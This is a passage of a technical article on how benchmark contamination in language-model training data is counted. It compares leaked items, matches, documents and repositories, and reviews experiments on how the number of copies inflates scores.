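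Duplicates can raise scores even without a leak into pre-training data, because copies of a test sample may be in the detector's training data. Soltaniani and Ghafari tested four detectors on a subset of 23,352 samples, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, scored 0.89 on the original data, 0.77 after they removed exact duplicates, and 0.65 when they tested it only on samples without any duplicates. GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, fell less, from 0.97 to 0.92 and then 0.90.

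Memorisation may not explain all of these drops. Removing duplicates also changes the test set, since a piece of code that counted twenty times now counts once. If the repeated samples were easier than the rest, the score would fall even for a detector that had memorised nothing.

### Almost the same question, with a different answer

Duplicates are harder to define in WinoGrande, because its paired sentences are nearly identical but have different answers. Removing one sentence from each pair would defeat the purpose of the benchmark, which is to check whether a model's answer changes when the key word does.

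A similarity search can easily treat the two sentences as the same. In the pair about the surgeons Sarah and Maria, each sentence has 15 words, counting the blank the model has to fill, and so 14 two-word runs. Changing "easier" to "harder" alters two runs, so the sentences share 12 of 16 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.75. If a training file contained only one of the sentences, a search with a threshold of 0.7 would still match it to both test items.

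Suppose a benchmark has 100 such pairs, and one sentence from each of 30 pairs has leaked. The leakage ratio is 30 / 200 = 15% of the sentences. If annotators accept the other sentence in each of those pairs as equivalent, the ratio doubles to 30%. Counting pairs instead of sentences also gives 30% if one leaked sentence is enough to count the pair, but 0% if both must have leaked. For a score that counts each sentence separately, 15% is the most natural figure, although a model that has seen one sentence with its answer may be helped or misled on the other.

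The WinoGrande set in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has 1,267 sentences, an odd number, so at least one lacks its partner. The paper doesn't treat its WinoGrande matches as leaks, but it marks them as wrong when it adjusts the scores, which lowers DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's WinoGrande score from 83.98 to 73.80. Because the overall score weights 20 benchmarks equally, this 10.18-point drop lowers it by about 0.5 points, roughly a third of the model's total loss of 1.5 points. For ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, the WinoGrande matches account for only about 0.6 of the 16.6 points lost. The questionable matches therefore make up the largest share of the loss for the models with the fewest real leaks.

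## Counting documents, matches or repositories instead

People who clean a training corpus delete documents, so they usually report how many they removed. The same search also gives the number of matches, which is often larger, and the affected share of the corpus, which is nearly always tiny. *K2-Horizon*, by the K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports all three. The team found 197,149 matches with benchmark items in 88,625 documents. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, the affected documents made up 0.01% of the data or less. None of these figures is a leakage count, and a reader could take them as evidence of a serious leak or of almost none.

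### How decon finds a match

The K2 team used a modified version of *decon*, a program from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Olmo models. *Olmo 3* describes the program's two phases. First, it takes short runs of tokens from each training document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of runs from the benchmarks. The sampled runs do not overlap, which saves time and misses little. For example, if five-token runs sit end to end, any copied passage of nine tokens contains at least one full run. When a run matches, the second phase extends the match in both directions and scores the overlap. Ai2 removed every document that scored above a threshold.

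The program compares an item's question, answer and passage separately. Ai2 adopted this approach after an early version mishandled DROP, whose items are short questions about a longer passage. Ai2 also began matching the full text of multiple-choice answers instead of the labels A to D.

The K2 team lengthened the runs for questions from five tokens to eight. In its version, rare runs add more to the score than common ones, and short items have to match more closely than long ones. A document with the whole item scores higher than one with only the question. The team removed documents that scored at least 0.85. About 172,000 of the matches (87%) scored 0.95 or more, so most are near-exact copies.

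decon's summary suits people who want to clean a corpus. Ai2's *Contamination Detection*, the program's introductory page, shows a run on 5.16 million web documents that took less than four minutes. It found 7,699 matches in 1,851 documents, or about four per document. An excerpt from one document suggests why there are so many: it strings together several physics questions, one about a lens with a silvered face and the next about finding two images with a convex lens. The program then lists the number of documents to remove for each benchmark, such as 652 for SciQ and 278 for MMLU. The summary does not include the number of different questions that leaked.

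### What the two columns leave open

*K2-Horizon* defines a match as a pair of one training document and one benchmark item. Nobody labelled the pairs by hand, so strictly speaking they are candidate pairs, although the high threshold should have excluded most false positives. For each benchmark, the paper reports the number of matches and of documents removed.

| Benchmark | Matches | Documents | Matches per document | Questions in the benchmark | Possible number of leaked items |
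|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117,227 | 66,296 | 1.8 | 15,858 | 2 to 15,858 |
| GSM8K (test questions) | 5,218 | 966 | 5.4 | 1,319 | 6 to 1,319 |
| BBH causal judgement | 565 | 32 | 17.7 | 187 | 18 to 187 |
| HumanEval+ | 353 | 341 | 1.0 | 164 | 2 to 164 |

(The MMLU figure includes 1,816 questions outside the test set. BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.)

The lower limits in the last column come from dividing matches by documents, as in the five-item example. GSM8K must have at least six leaked items (5,218 / 966 ≈ 5.4, rounded up) and can have at most 1,319, the number of questions in its test set. The published columns are therefore consistent with a leakage ratio as low as 0.5% or as high as 100%.

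GSM8K is probably near the upper end of the range. Its matching documents contain more than five test questions each on average, as is typical of exercise collections, and Ai2 found the complete benchmark in the data it had gathered for Olmo 3. This evidence comes from outside the table, however. For MMLU, almost the whole range is consistent with the table's columns.

Match counts do give a lower bound on the average number of copies per leaked item. The number of leaked items can't exceed the size of the benchmark, so the average is at least the number of matches divided by that size. In the K2 data, this gives at least 7.4 copies for MMLU, 4.0 for GSM8K and 2.2 for HumanEval+. The bound doesn't show how many of a benchmark's items leaked.

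Codeforces, a set of problems from programming contests, has 3,826 matches in 3,730 documents. Nearly all of those documents match only one problem each, since at most 96 can match more than one. The number of different leaked problems could still be small if many documents discuss the same ones.

The document column counts a document once for every benchmark it matches, so its 23 entries add up to 117,424, which is 28,799 more than the 88,625 documents the team removed. MMLU and MMLU-Pro alone have 66,296 + 32,728 = 99,024 documents between them. At least

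99,024 − 88,625 = 10,399

documents must therefore match both. This is what we should expect, since MMLU-Pro reuses many of MMLU's questions. The two benchmarks supply 84.6% of all the matches, and a good part of that is probably the same questions counted under two names.

The total also depends on the list of benchmarks. The K2 team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed contamination only for the 18 whose results it reports. Scanning the same corpus for more benchmarks can only raise the number of contaminated documents. The published total also leaves out 12,616 matches in 8,462 documents from two collections that the team was still cleaning.

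### One question, several references

The number of matches can also be too high because decon can store the same multiple-choice question several times. *Evaluation Dataset Management*, the program's guide to preparing benchmarks, explains that each combination of a question and an answer option normally becomes a separate reference. Its example pairs an MMLU question about the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q with the answer "0", which is marked as wrong. The right answer, 4, is in another reference with the same question.

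The guide's default set lists 63,432 questions for MMLU, which is four times 15,858. For GSM8K, which has no answer options, it lists 8,792, the number of questions in the training and test sets combined.

Suppose a web page reprints ten MMLU questions, each with all four options. A search that counts every reference could return 40 matches in one document, although only ten items have leaked.

*K2-Horizon* does not specify whether its matches count questions or references. Its MMLU figure of 117,227 matches is almost twice the number of references, so unpacking can't explain all of it. The matches are spread over 66,296 documents, which leaves 50,931 matches beyond the first in each document. A document that matched all four options of a question accounts for at least three of these, so at most 16,977 documents, about a quarter, can have done so.

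The leakage count would be easy to recover from the full list of matches. Each decon reference includes the benchmark's name, its configuration, the split (training, validation or test) and the question's position in that split. Grouping the matches by those four fields gives one group per item in a benchmark such as MMLU. Two other fields look like identifiers but would give the wrong count. The `doc_id` field numbers the references, not training documents. The other field is a fingerprint of the passage, question and answer together, so it differs between the options of one question.

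The split matters because developers search for different ones. For GSM8K and ARC, the K2 team counted only matches with test questions. Ai2 removed matches with every split of its benchmarks, since it sometimes evaluates models on training questions to get a larger sample. This removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples, many of them from Flan, a public collection of instructions built partly from benchmarks. Those examples count as deletions but not as leaks of the DROP test set. The denominator of a leakage ratio has to cover the same splits as the numerator. If all 1,319 GSM8K test questions leaked and nothing else did, the leaked questions would be 100% of the test set but only 15% of the full 8,792 questions.

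### The share of documents and the share of items

Gowtham and colleagues also use decon. They divide their 243 matching documents by the 62 million in the corpus, get a rate of about 0.0004%, and call the contamination negligible relative to corpus size. This is correct as a description of the corpus, but it has very little to do with whether the benchmark scores are reliable.

If the 322 contaminated instances reported for MMLU are distinct questions, 2.3% of the 14,042 questions in the test set have leaked. The 117 matching documents make up 0.0002% of the corpus, so the share of questions that leaked is about 12,000 times the share of documents that match.

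The two shares are connected. D is the number of documents in the corpus, i is the average number of items per matched document, and c is the average number of copies per leaked item. The number of pairs is both F × i and L × c, so

L / N = (F / D) × (D / N) × (i / c).

The middle factor makes the difference so large because a corpus has far more documents than a benchmark has questions, in this case about 4,400 times as many. In an extreme example, one file in a corpus of 62 million documents contains all 164 HumanEval problems. The share of contaminated documents is 1 in 62 million, but the leakage ratio is 100%.

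Gowtham and colleagues' 322 instances are probably pairs, however. Their two columns, documents and instances, correspond closely to the document and match totals in decon's summary. If they also used decon's usual format for multiple-choice questions, one question could supply four instances. At four per question, the 322 instances would come from about 81 questions, or 0.6% of the test set. CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, has 34 instances in nine documents. Counting each option separately could explain that, but so could a few pages with several questions each.

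Adding clean documents lowers the share of contaminated documents without removing any leaks. In *MeditronFO*, the training data began as 600,361 rows, mostly one question and answer each, and the team removed 4,197 (0.70%) as contaminated. Of these, 4,113 came from a collection of existing medical questions, or 1.9% of its 216,285 rows. The other three parts of the data consist of new questions written by a language model and lost only 84 rows in total. Including them lowers the share of contaminated rows by almost two thirds, from 1.9% to 0.70%.

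Rows are closer to items than web pages are, because a row usually holds one question. The benchmark columns in *MeditronFO* add up to 4,272, which is 75 more than the number of rows removed, so at most 75 rows (1.8% of those removed) matched more than one benchmark. In the K2 data, the corresponding excess is 28,799, or 32% of the documents removed.

*MeditronFO* removed exactly 1,000 rows from its training data because they overlapped with PubMedQA, a benchmark about medical research papers. PubMedQA has 1,000 expert-labelled questions, so the training data probably contained all of them. If so, rows that made up only 0.17% of the training data leaked 100% of the labelled questions.

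### Why two searches of one corpus disagree

Papers can also report different shares of contaminated items for the same benchmark and corpus. *Infini-gram mini* reports that 27.7% of MMLU entries are dirty in DCLM-baseline. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found matches for 0.64% of MMLU items in the same corpus.

Most of the difference probably comes from how much text each search covered. Kim and colleagues checked a sample of up to one million documents, and DCLM-baseline has roughly three billion. If the sample contains a fraction f of the documents, an item with c copies has a

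1 − (1 − f)^c

chance of turning up in it. With f = 1/3,000, an item with one copy has a chance of about 0.03%, and an item with 100 copies has a chance of about 3%. An item needs around 2,000 copies before the sample is as likely as not to contain one.

On average, a random sample has the same share of matching documents as the full corpus, whatever the sample's size. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM-baseline, compares several corpora by the percentage of documents that contain an MMLU question and one of its options. The researchers could therefore use a tenth of one rival corpus and a 10-billion-token sample of another without biasing the comparison. Counting leaked items in the same samples would have made both rivals look much cleaner. *DataComp-LM* warns that the percentages are probably too high, because the researchers chose a rule that puts catching every leak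 ahead of avoiding false alarms.

The matching rules also differ. *Infini-gram mini* cuts each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and labels the entry dirty if at least 80% of the strings occur somewhere in the corpus. The strings need not occur in the same document, so an entry could be dirty without forming a duplicate pair with any single document. Kim and colleagues flag an item if a single run of 13 words matches. This is a looser test for a long item, because one common sentence is enough, but an item with fewer than 13 words can't match at all. That may be one reason they found no matches for CommonsenseQA in any of their four corpora.

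| Search | What counts as a match | Result for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| *Infini-gram mini* | At least 80% of the question's 50-character strings occur in the corpus | 27.7% of items |
| Kim and colleagues | One 13-word run occurs in a sample of up to a million documents | 0.64% of items |
| Gowtham and colleagues | A decon score above a set threshold | 117 documents, or 0.0002% |
| *K2-Horizon* | A decon score of at least 0.85 | 66,296 documents |

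The first two rows allow a rough check. When f is small, the share of items found in the sample can't be much more than f times the average number of copies. To reach 0.64% with f = 1/3,000, MMLU items would need about 19 copies each on average, or about 70 if only the 27.7% had any. Popular exam questions could have that many copies, but it is more likely that some of the matches are common phrases that the 13-word rule accepts and the 80% rule doesn't.

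The result also depends on which part of the item people search for. On Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a web page where people can submit benchmarks for checking, the instructions are to choose the question for question-answering sets and the passage for reading tests. A match on a passage is much weaker evidence than a match on a question. The highest rate in Kim and colleagues' audit was 11.25%, for items from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, in the FineWeb-Edu corpus. But they point out that every model receives the passage during the test anyway, and that a match on it can't include the answer.

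### Leaks that arrive together

BigCloneBench's leakage ratio of 55.7% comes almost entirely from one repository, cragkhit/elasticsearch, whose files match 504 of the 508 leaked items. The annotators confirmed 513 duplicate pairs for the benchmark, so at most nine involve other repositories. Without cragkhit/elasticsearch, BigCloneBench would have had between four and nine leaked items and a leakage ratio of 1% or less.

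This matters when applying the result to another model. An ordinary margin of error treats the 912 items as independent draws and gives a range of about 52.5% to 58.9%. But the items from that repository aren't independent, because whether they leak depends on whether the corpus includes it. For a model trained on similar code from different repositories, the ratio could easily be close to zero.

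A simple check is to recalculate the ratio after leaving out each repository in turn. If the ratio barely changes, the leaks come from many places and other corpora will probably have them too. If it falls sharply, as it does for BigCloneBench, the researchers should name the repository so that others can search their own data for it. That one repository accounts for 504 of the 1,530 leaked items in all 83 benchmarks, about a third, so leaving it out would also lower the pooled ratio from 1.4% to about 0.9%.

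Researchers can also treat a whole repository as the unit and test whether a model has trained on it. This suits benchmarks that take many tasks from a few projects, but the share of repositories that test positive can differ greatly from the share of tasks affected. SWE-Bench-verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 repositories, and 231 of them come from Django. If only Django tested positive, that would be 8% of the repositories, but 46% of the tasks might have leaked. The test would not show that any particular task had leaked, because a model can train on Django's code without training on the bug reports or fixes in the benchmark.

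Such tests usually end in a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the model had not trained on the repository. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, about one clean repository in 20 still tests positive. If somebody runs 580 tests on clean repositories, the expected number of false alarms is

580 × 0.05 = 29.

If no repository had leaked and the tests were independent, the number of positive results would mostly fall between 19 and 39. A study that reports 35 positives out of 580 has found almost no evidence of leakage, whereas 150 would be strong evidence that at least some of the repositories had leaked. Even then, many of the 150 would be false alarms, and the count alone wouldn't show which ones.

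A stricter cut-off of 0.05 divided by 580, or about 0.00009, keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it will miss many real leaks. It also helps to know whether the tests are independent. Forks share most of their code, and models from the same company often share training data, so one accidental similarity can produce several positive results at once. The expected number of false alarms at the 0.05 cut-off is still 29, but the actual number can be much further from 29 than if the tests were independent.

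### When groups join unlike files

Groups of similar files, such as those in Larson and Leach's malware study, are another possible unit. The number of groups is a reasonable estimate of how many different texts or pictures a collection contains, provided the chains of links are short.

A few links can connect unlike pictures. Two unrelated 64-bit fingerprints typically differ in about half their bits, or 32, so eight of Larson and Leach's four-bit links are enough to connect them, and 16 can connect fingerprints that differ in every bit.

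The same can happen with Jaccard similarity. Suppose the first file contains pieces 1 to 20, the second contains pieces 4 to 23, and each later file starts three pieces after the one before. Neighbouring files share 17 of 23 distinct pieces, a similarity of 0.74, so a threshold of 0.7 links them. The eighth file contains pieces 22 to 41 and shares none with the first.

If the first file is in the training data and the other seven are benchmark items, the count depends heavily on the rule. Only the second file forms a pair with the first, because similarity to the first file drops to 14/26 ≈ 0.54 by the third. Counting by pairs gives one leaked item, counting every benchmark item in the group gives seven, and the number of groups is one.

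Where links are less reliable than those between Larson and Leach's malware pictures, researchers can check for bad chains by comparing the two least similar members of each large group. If these clearly differ, researchers can split the group or require every member to resemble one central file.

### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Question it answers | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked item | How many of the benchmark's questions were in the training data? | Anyone interpreting a score or choosing a benchmark |
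| Duplicate pair, or match | How often did the training data repeat those questions? | Researchers studying memorisation, and anyone planning a manual check |
| Document | How many files have to go? | Developers cleaning a corpus |
| Share of documents | How common is benchmark text in this corpus? | Researchers comparing corpora, especially from samples of different sizes |
| Repository or website | How many separate sources did the leaks come from? | Anyone tracing a leak or predicting whether another corpus has it |
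| Group of similar files | How many different texts are there? | Developers removing duplicates or separating training data from test data |

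## Whether the number of copies matters for scores

The leakage count treats an item the same whether it has one copy or fifty. That suits a benchmark score, which gives every item the same weight. It also suits people who clean a benchmark, because they have to keep or delete each item as a whole. Zhou and colleagues, for example, released versions of their 83 benchmarks without any of the leaked items, regardless of how many copies each item had.

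The argument for including copies in the count is that most readers want to know how far a score is *inflated*, meaning how much higher it is than it would have been without the leak. Models memorize text better the more often they train on it. If one copy has almost no effect and fifty copies let a model recite the answer, two benchmarks with the same leakage ratio can have very different inflation.

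Several groups have tested this by inserting benchmark items into training data a known number of times.

### Experiments with known numbers of copies

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of four sizes on educational web pages. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and kept 10,000 of them out of the training data. They inserted each of the others 4, 12, 32 or 144 times at random places in the data. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio.

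| Parameters | Not in the training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

(The figures are the share of questions answered correctly. The paper's description of the method gives 36 copies instead of 32.)

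More copies raise accuracy here, but each extra copy eventually adds very little. For the largest model, the first four copies add about 3.9 points each, and the last 112 add about 0.03 points each.

This is why the average number of copies per leaked item is also a poor guide to inflation. Suppose 35 items have leaked and there are 420 duplicate pairs, an average of 12 copies. If every item has 12 copies, the largest model should answer about 82% of them correctly. If 33 items have four copies and two have 144, the totals are the same, but the expected accuracy is only

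(33 × 67.6 + 2 × 95.4) / 35 ≈ 69%.

A paper can avoid the problem by including one line that lists how many items have at least one copy, at least two, at least three and so on. For the five-item example from the beginning, where A has four copies and B and C have one each, the list is 3, 1, 1, 1. The first number is the leakage count, and the numbers add up to six, the number of duplicate pairs, because an item with c copies is counted c times.

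Bordt and colleagues left out single copies because in early trials these often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) included them in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, each in a clean version and a version with inserted texts. They inserted each test question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. They also removed 7,540 documents that already matched the inserted texts, so the numbers of copies should be accurate. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks: PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

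More copies can also lower a score. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande items into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models on the same items as sentences with a blank to fill. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. The models also did worse on the opposite-answer twin of a sentence they had trained on than on new sentences. Annotators who accept the twin as a duplicate would therefore mark an item as leaked even though the leak makes it harder.

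Older work suggested that single copies were harmless. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) cites Magar and Schwartz (2022) for the finding that one copy barely affects benchmark performance. Its own test for leaks detected every benchmark inserted at least ten times, but not one inserted only once. Carlini and colleagues (2022), cited by Bordt and colleagues, also found that models mainly memorise text that occurs often. However, Magar and Schwartz's models had only about 0.3 billion parameters, and larger models need fewer copies.

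### Model size, training data and position

When Bordt and colleagues trained all their models on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points for the smallest model and 20 points for the largest. Wei and colleagues' results for MMLU show the same pattern in a measure of memorization. The figures below are the probability that a model predicts a random question from its training data better than a random question outside that data. A model with no memorization of the questions would score about 0.5.

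| Model (500 billion tokens) | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More training data weakens the effect of the copies. With 12 copies of each question, Bordt and colleagues' smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Wei and colleagues found that nearly all kinds of inserted text were harder to recover from models trained on 500 billion tokens than from those trained on 100 billion.

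The reason is that models forget. Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early in training and then continued with clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of text, the model did no better on questions with 144 copies than on new ones. New text seems to matter for forgetting, since part of the memory remained when the model instead kept training on the same 100 million tokens. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model from Ai2. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

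Copies near the start of training matter least. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a model given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. A model given them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model given them throughout. Bordt and colleagues found instead that evenly spread copies had the strongest effect. But they placed copies at random, so positions differed only by chance. An item with four copies has only a 1 in 256 chance of having all of them in the last quarter, so Wei and colleagues' direct test is probably the better evidence about late copies.

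Large models today usually train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, which suggests that a few copies scattered through pre-training often do little harm. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, and larger models are affected more by copies while more training data reduces the effect.

### Written solutions need more copies

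In most of these tests, the model only has to prefer the right option to a few wrong ones. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied problems that require a written solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, using a separate model for each number of copies of the MATH test set in the training data, from 0 to 3,162. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems.

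The scores stayed near those of the clean models with up to ten copies of the test set, but jumped to the maximum at around 100 copies. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up a very large share of the training data, about 2% for the largest model and 20% for the smallest.

A model can remember part of a solution without being able to reproduce it. After training on even one copy, nearly all the models assigned noticeably higher probability to the reference solutions, but they were no better at solving the problems. To reproduce a long solution, a model has to get every step right, and one wrong token may lead to more. Random sampling makes such errors more likely. Raising the sampling temperature (how freely the model picks less likely tokens) from 0 to 1 cut the scores by a factor of up to 40 with 1,000 copies, and by a factor of about two with ten copies or fewer.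 The same leak can therefore inflate a score greatly under one evaluation setting and hardly at all under another.

### Files are not exposures

All these experiments control the number of *exposures*, the occasions on which a model trains on an item. A contamination search counts files. The two numbers can differ for several reasons:

- If people searched the raw corpus, a filter may have deleted some of the files before training.
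- Developers often use only part of a large web corpus, and repeat small collections that they consider valuable.
- A model may go through the whole corpus several times. Each full pass is an *epoch*.

The expected number of exposures is the sum, over the matching files that survive filtering, of the average number of times the model trains on each file. Suppose item A has eight matching files in a web corpus, and the developers train on a random half of that corpus. Item B has two matching files in a textbook collection that they repeat four times. The expected exposures are

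A: 8 × 0.5 = 4

B: 2 × 4 = 8.

Item B has a quarter as many files but twice as many exposures. Sampling can also leave a leaked file out of training entirely. Wei and colleagues' 100-billion-token training set is the first fifth of their 500-billion-token corpus, so it leaves out most of the corpus's files.

Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's data after its developers had removed near-duplicates, so their counts need no correction for that filter. But the counts aren't adjusted for how often StarCoder trained on each file, so the average of 1.27 copies per leaked item is not the average number of times the model trained on each item.

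The copies in real corpora also differ from those in the experiments. Bordt and colleagues inserted exact copies, as did Wei and colleagues in their main models. A deduplication filter would have removed most of these, and the copies it misses are mainly ones that people changed. Wei and colleagues also made sure that no inserted text was split between two training sequences, the blocks of text that a model processes at one time. Ordinary documents can be split, so a model may see a question in one block and its answer in another. One exposure in an experiment therefore probably affects scores more than one matching file in a corpus.

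### StarCoder on leaked APPS problems

Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether leakage inflates scores. They split the 5,000 test problems in APPS into leaked problems and the rest, and ran three sizes of StarCoder on both groups. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes all the tests.

| Model | Pass@1, leaked | Pass@1, other | Pass@2, leaked | Pass@2, other | Pass@3, leaked | Pass@3, other |
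|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B | 4.4% | 0.9% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| StarCoder-3B | 3.7% | 0.4% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| StarCoder-1B | 3.7% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.9% |

StarCoder-7B's pass@1 is 4.9 times as high on the leaked problems, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that leakage has a significant impact on evaluation.

The number of leaked test problems isn't reported, but it can be inferred from the percentages. Researchers usually calculate pass@k by averaging over every choice of k attempts from those they generated. With three attempts, a problem that the model solves once counts as 1/3 for pass@1, 2/3 for pass@2 and 1 for pass@3. The scores on leaked problems rise in exactly this proportion, so the models probably solved each problem they got right in only one of three attempts. The pass@3 figures of 13.3% and 11.1% then fit 6 and 5 solved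 problems out of 45 leaked ones.

The test set could have either 45 or 90 leaked problems, since APPS has only 108 leaked items in total. The test set is half of APPS, so about 54 would be expected, which is much closer to 45. If 45 is correct, the factor of 4.9 is based on six solved problems.

Six solved problems is still more than chance would explain, since at the 2.2% rate for other problems, StarCoder-7B would solve about one of 45. But the leaked problems may be easier. APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare problems of equal difficulty. Many of the copies come from collections of LeetCode solutions, and people are more likely to publish solutions to problems they can solve. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that easier Codeforces problems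 were more likely to have an equivalent in the training data.

The results don't look much like recitation either. A model that had memorized a solution would probably produce it in more than one of three attempts. On the other problems, StarCoder-7B averaged about 1.2 successes in three attempts per problem it solved (3 × 0.9 / 2.2), so it was no more consistent on the leaked ones. Six problems are only weak evidence, but the result fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found for written solutions with few copies.

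Even if leakage caused the whole difference, it would hardly affect the benchmark's score. The gap in pass@1 is 3.5 points, and 45 problems are 0.9% of the test set, so the inflation would be

0.009 × 3.5 ≈ 0.03 points.

A better estimate of inflation requires comparing the model with the same model trained without the leak. Wei and colleagues' pairs of models allow this comparison, and because they assigned the numbers of copies at random, easy questions were no more likely than hard ones to have many copies. Most developers can't afford to train a large model twice, so *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that they insert some test items a known number of times, measure how the model behaves on them, and use the results to correct the scores on other items. This kind of correction requires knowing the number of copies. The paper tested the method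 on Wei and colleagues' models, using half of the inserted items for calibration and the other half to build test sets in which 30% of the items had leaked, and then compared the corrected scores with those of the clean model.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* adjusts scores by marking every reproduced item as wrong, and calls the result the *Anti-Hack score*. This adjustment lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's score from 85.17 to 68.55. The drop equals the inflation only if the model would have failed every leaked item without the leak.

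Let r be the leakage ratio, a the model's accuracy on the leaked items, and u its accuracy on the others. Let q be the accuracy it would have had on the leaked items if they had not leaked. Then:

- The reported score is r × a + (1 − r) × u.
- The Anti-Hack score is (1 − r) × u.
- The score without the leak would be r × q + (1 − r) × u, if the leak had no effect on the other items.

The inflation is therefore r × (a − q), but the Anti-Hack score subtracts r × a, which is r × q too much. For a capable model on an easy benchmark, q can be close to 1, and then almost all of the deduction is excess.

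The deduction also limits how high a score can be. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so no model with that record could get more than 6/164, or 3.66%, however well it programs. That is exactly the score it received. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of items that the model did not reproduce gives its accuracy on those items alone:

| Benchmark | Reported score | Anti-Hack score | Items not reproduced | Accuracy on those items |
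|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.00 | 3.66 | 6 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.60 | 14.20 | 73 | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 91.21 | 17.21 | about 263 | about 86.5% |

The model did nearly as well on these items as on the full benchmarks. This doesn't prove that the leak was harmless, because the remaining items may have leaked too. For example, the paper's strictest rule does not count an item that the model wrote out only in part. If a probe misses many leaks, the Anti-Hack score can still be higher than the model would have scored without any leak.

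*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls the Anti-Hack score conservative, which is fair if that means the model gets no credit for an item it demonstrably reproduced. The score helps check whether a model's lead over others depends on such items. Like the leakage count, it does not account for the number of copies.

Removing the leaked items and recalculating the score avoids the artificial limit, but it can underestimate inflation. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers on a public collection of brain scans. Of its 1,600 test images, 460 (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the training set. Removing these images lowered accuracy by only about 0.9 points on average across nine types of model. But the remaining images still shared patients with the training set. Among the test images whose patients the researchers could trace,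 95.5% showed someone who also appeared in the training set. A score that barely changes after leaked items are removed may mean that there was no inflation, or that the score on the remaining items is inflated too.

### Reworded duplicates

Language benchmarks have a similar problem with training examples that pose the same task in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call such examples *semantic duplicates*, and training on them *soft contamination*. An example counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so it can be a more general problem with the same algorithm. They searched all the data from the later training stages of Olmo 3 and 1% of its pre-training data, using embeddings to retrieve the closest texts and a language model to judge whether they were duplicates.

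Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. No common decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs on its own, and all of them together removed 10.87% for Codeforces and 0.57% for MBPP. Zhou and colleagues' search found only 4 of 974 MBPP problems (0.4%) in StarCoder's training data. The corpora and definitions differ, but a search that relies on shared strings would miss most semantic duplicates.

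The Codeforces figure depends heavily on how many matches are checked. Only 28.4% of the problems had a semantic duplicate as their closest match, and the 75.9% comes from checking the 100 closest matches in each of five datasets. Checking more matches also gives the judge more chances to accept a false one. Spiesberger and colleagues reduced this risk by having a stronger model check the accepted pairs. They regard their figures as lower bounds because the judge missed some real duplicates and they searched only a small part of the pre-training data.

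To measure the effect on scores, they *fine-tuned* three models (trained them further on a small dataset). They used MuSR, a set of story-form reasoning problems, because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's later training data. For half of its 250 items, they included four reworded versions each in a set of 10,000 training examples. This matches the rate they had estimated for MBPP, about four duplicates of each item per 10,000 examples. The table shows the gain over models fine-tuned without the duplicates.

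| Model | Items with duplicates | Items without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.9 points | +11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 points | +9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.3 points | +11.4 points |

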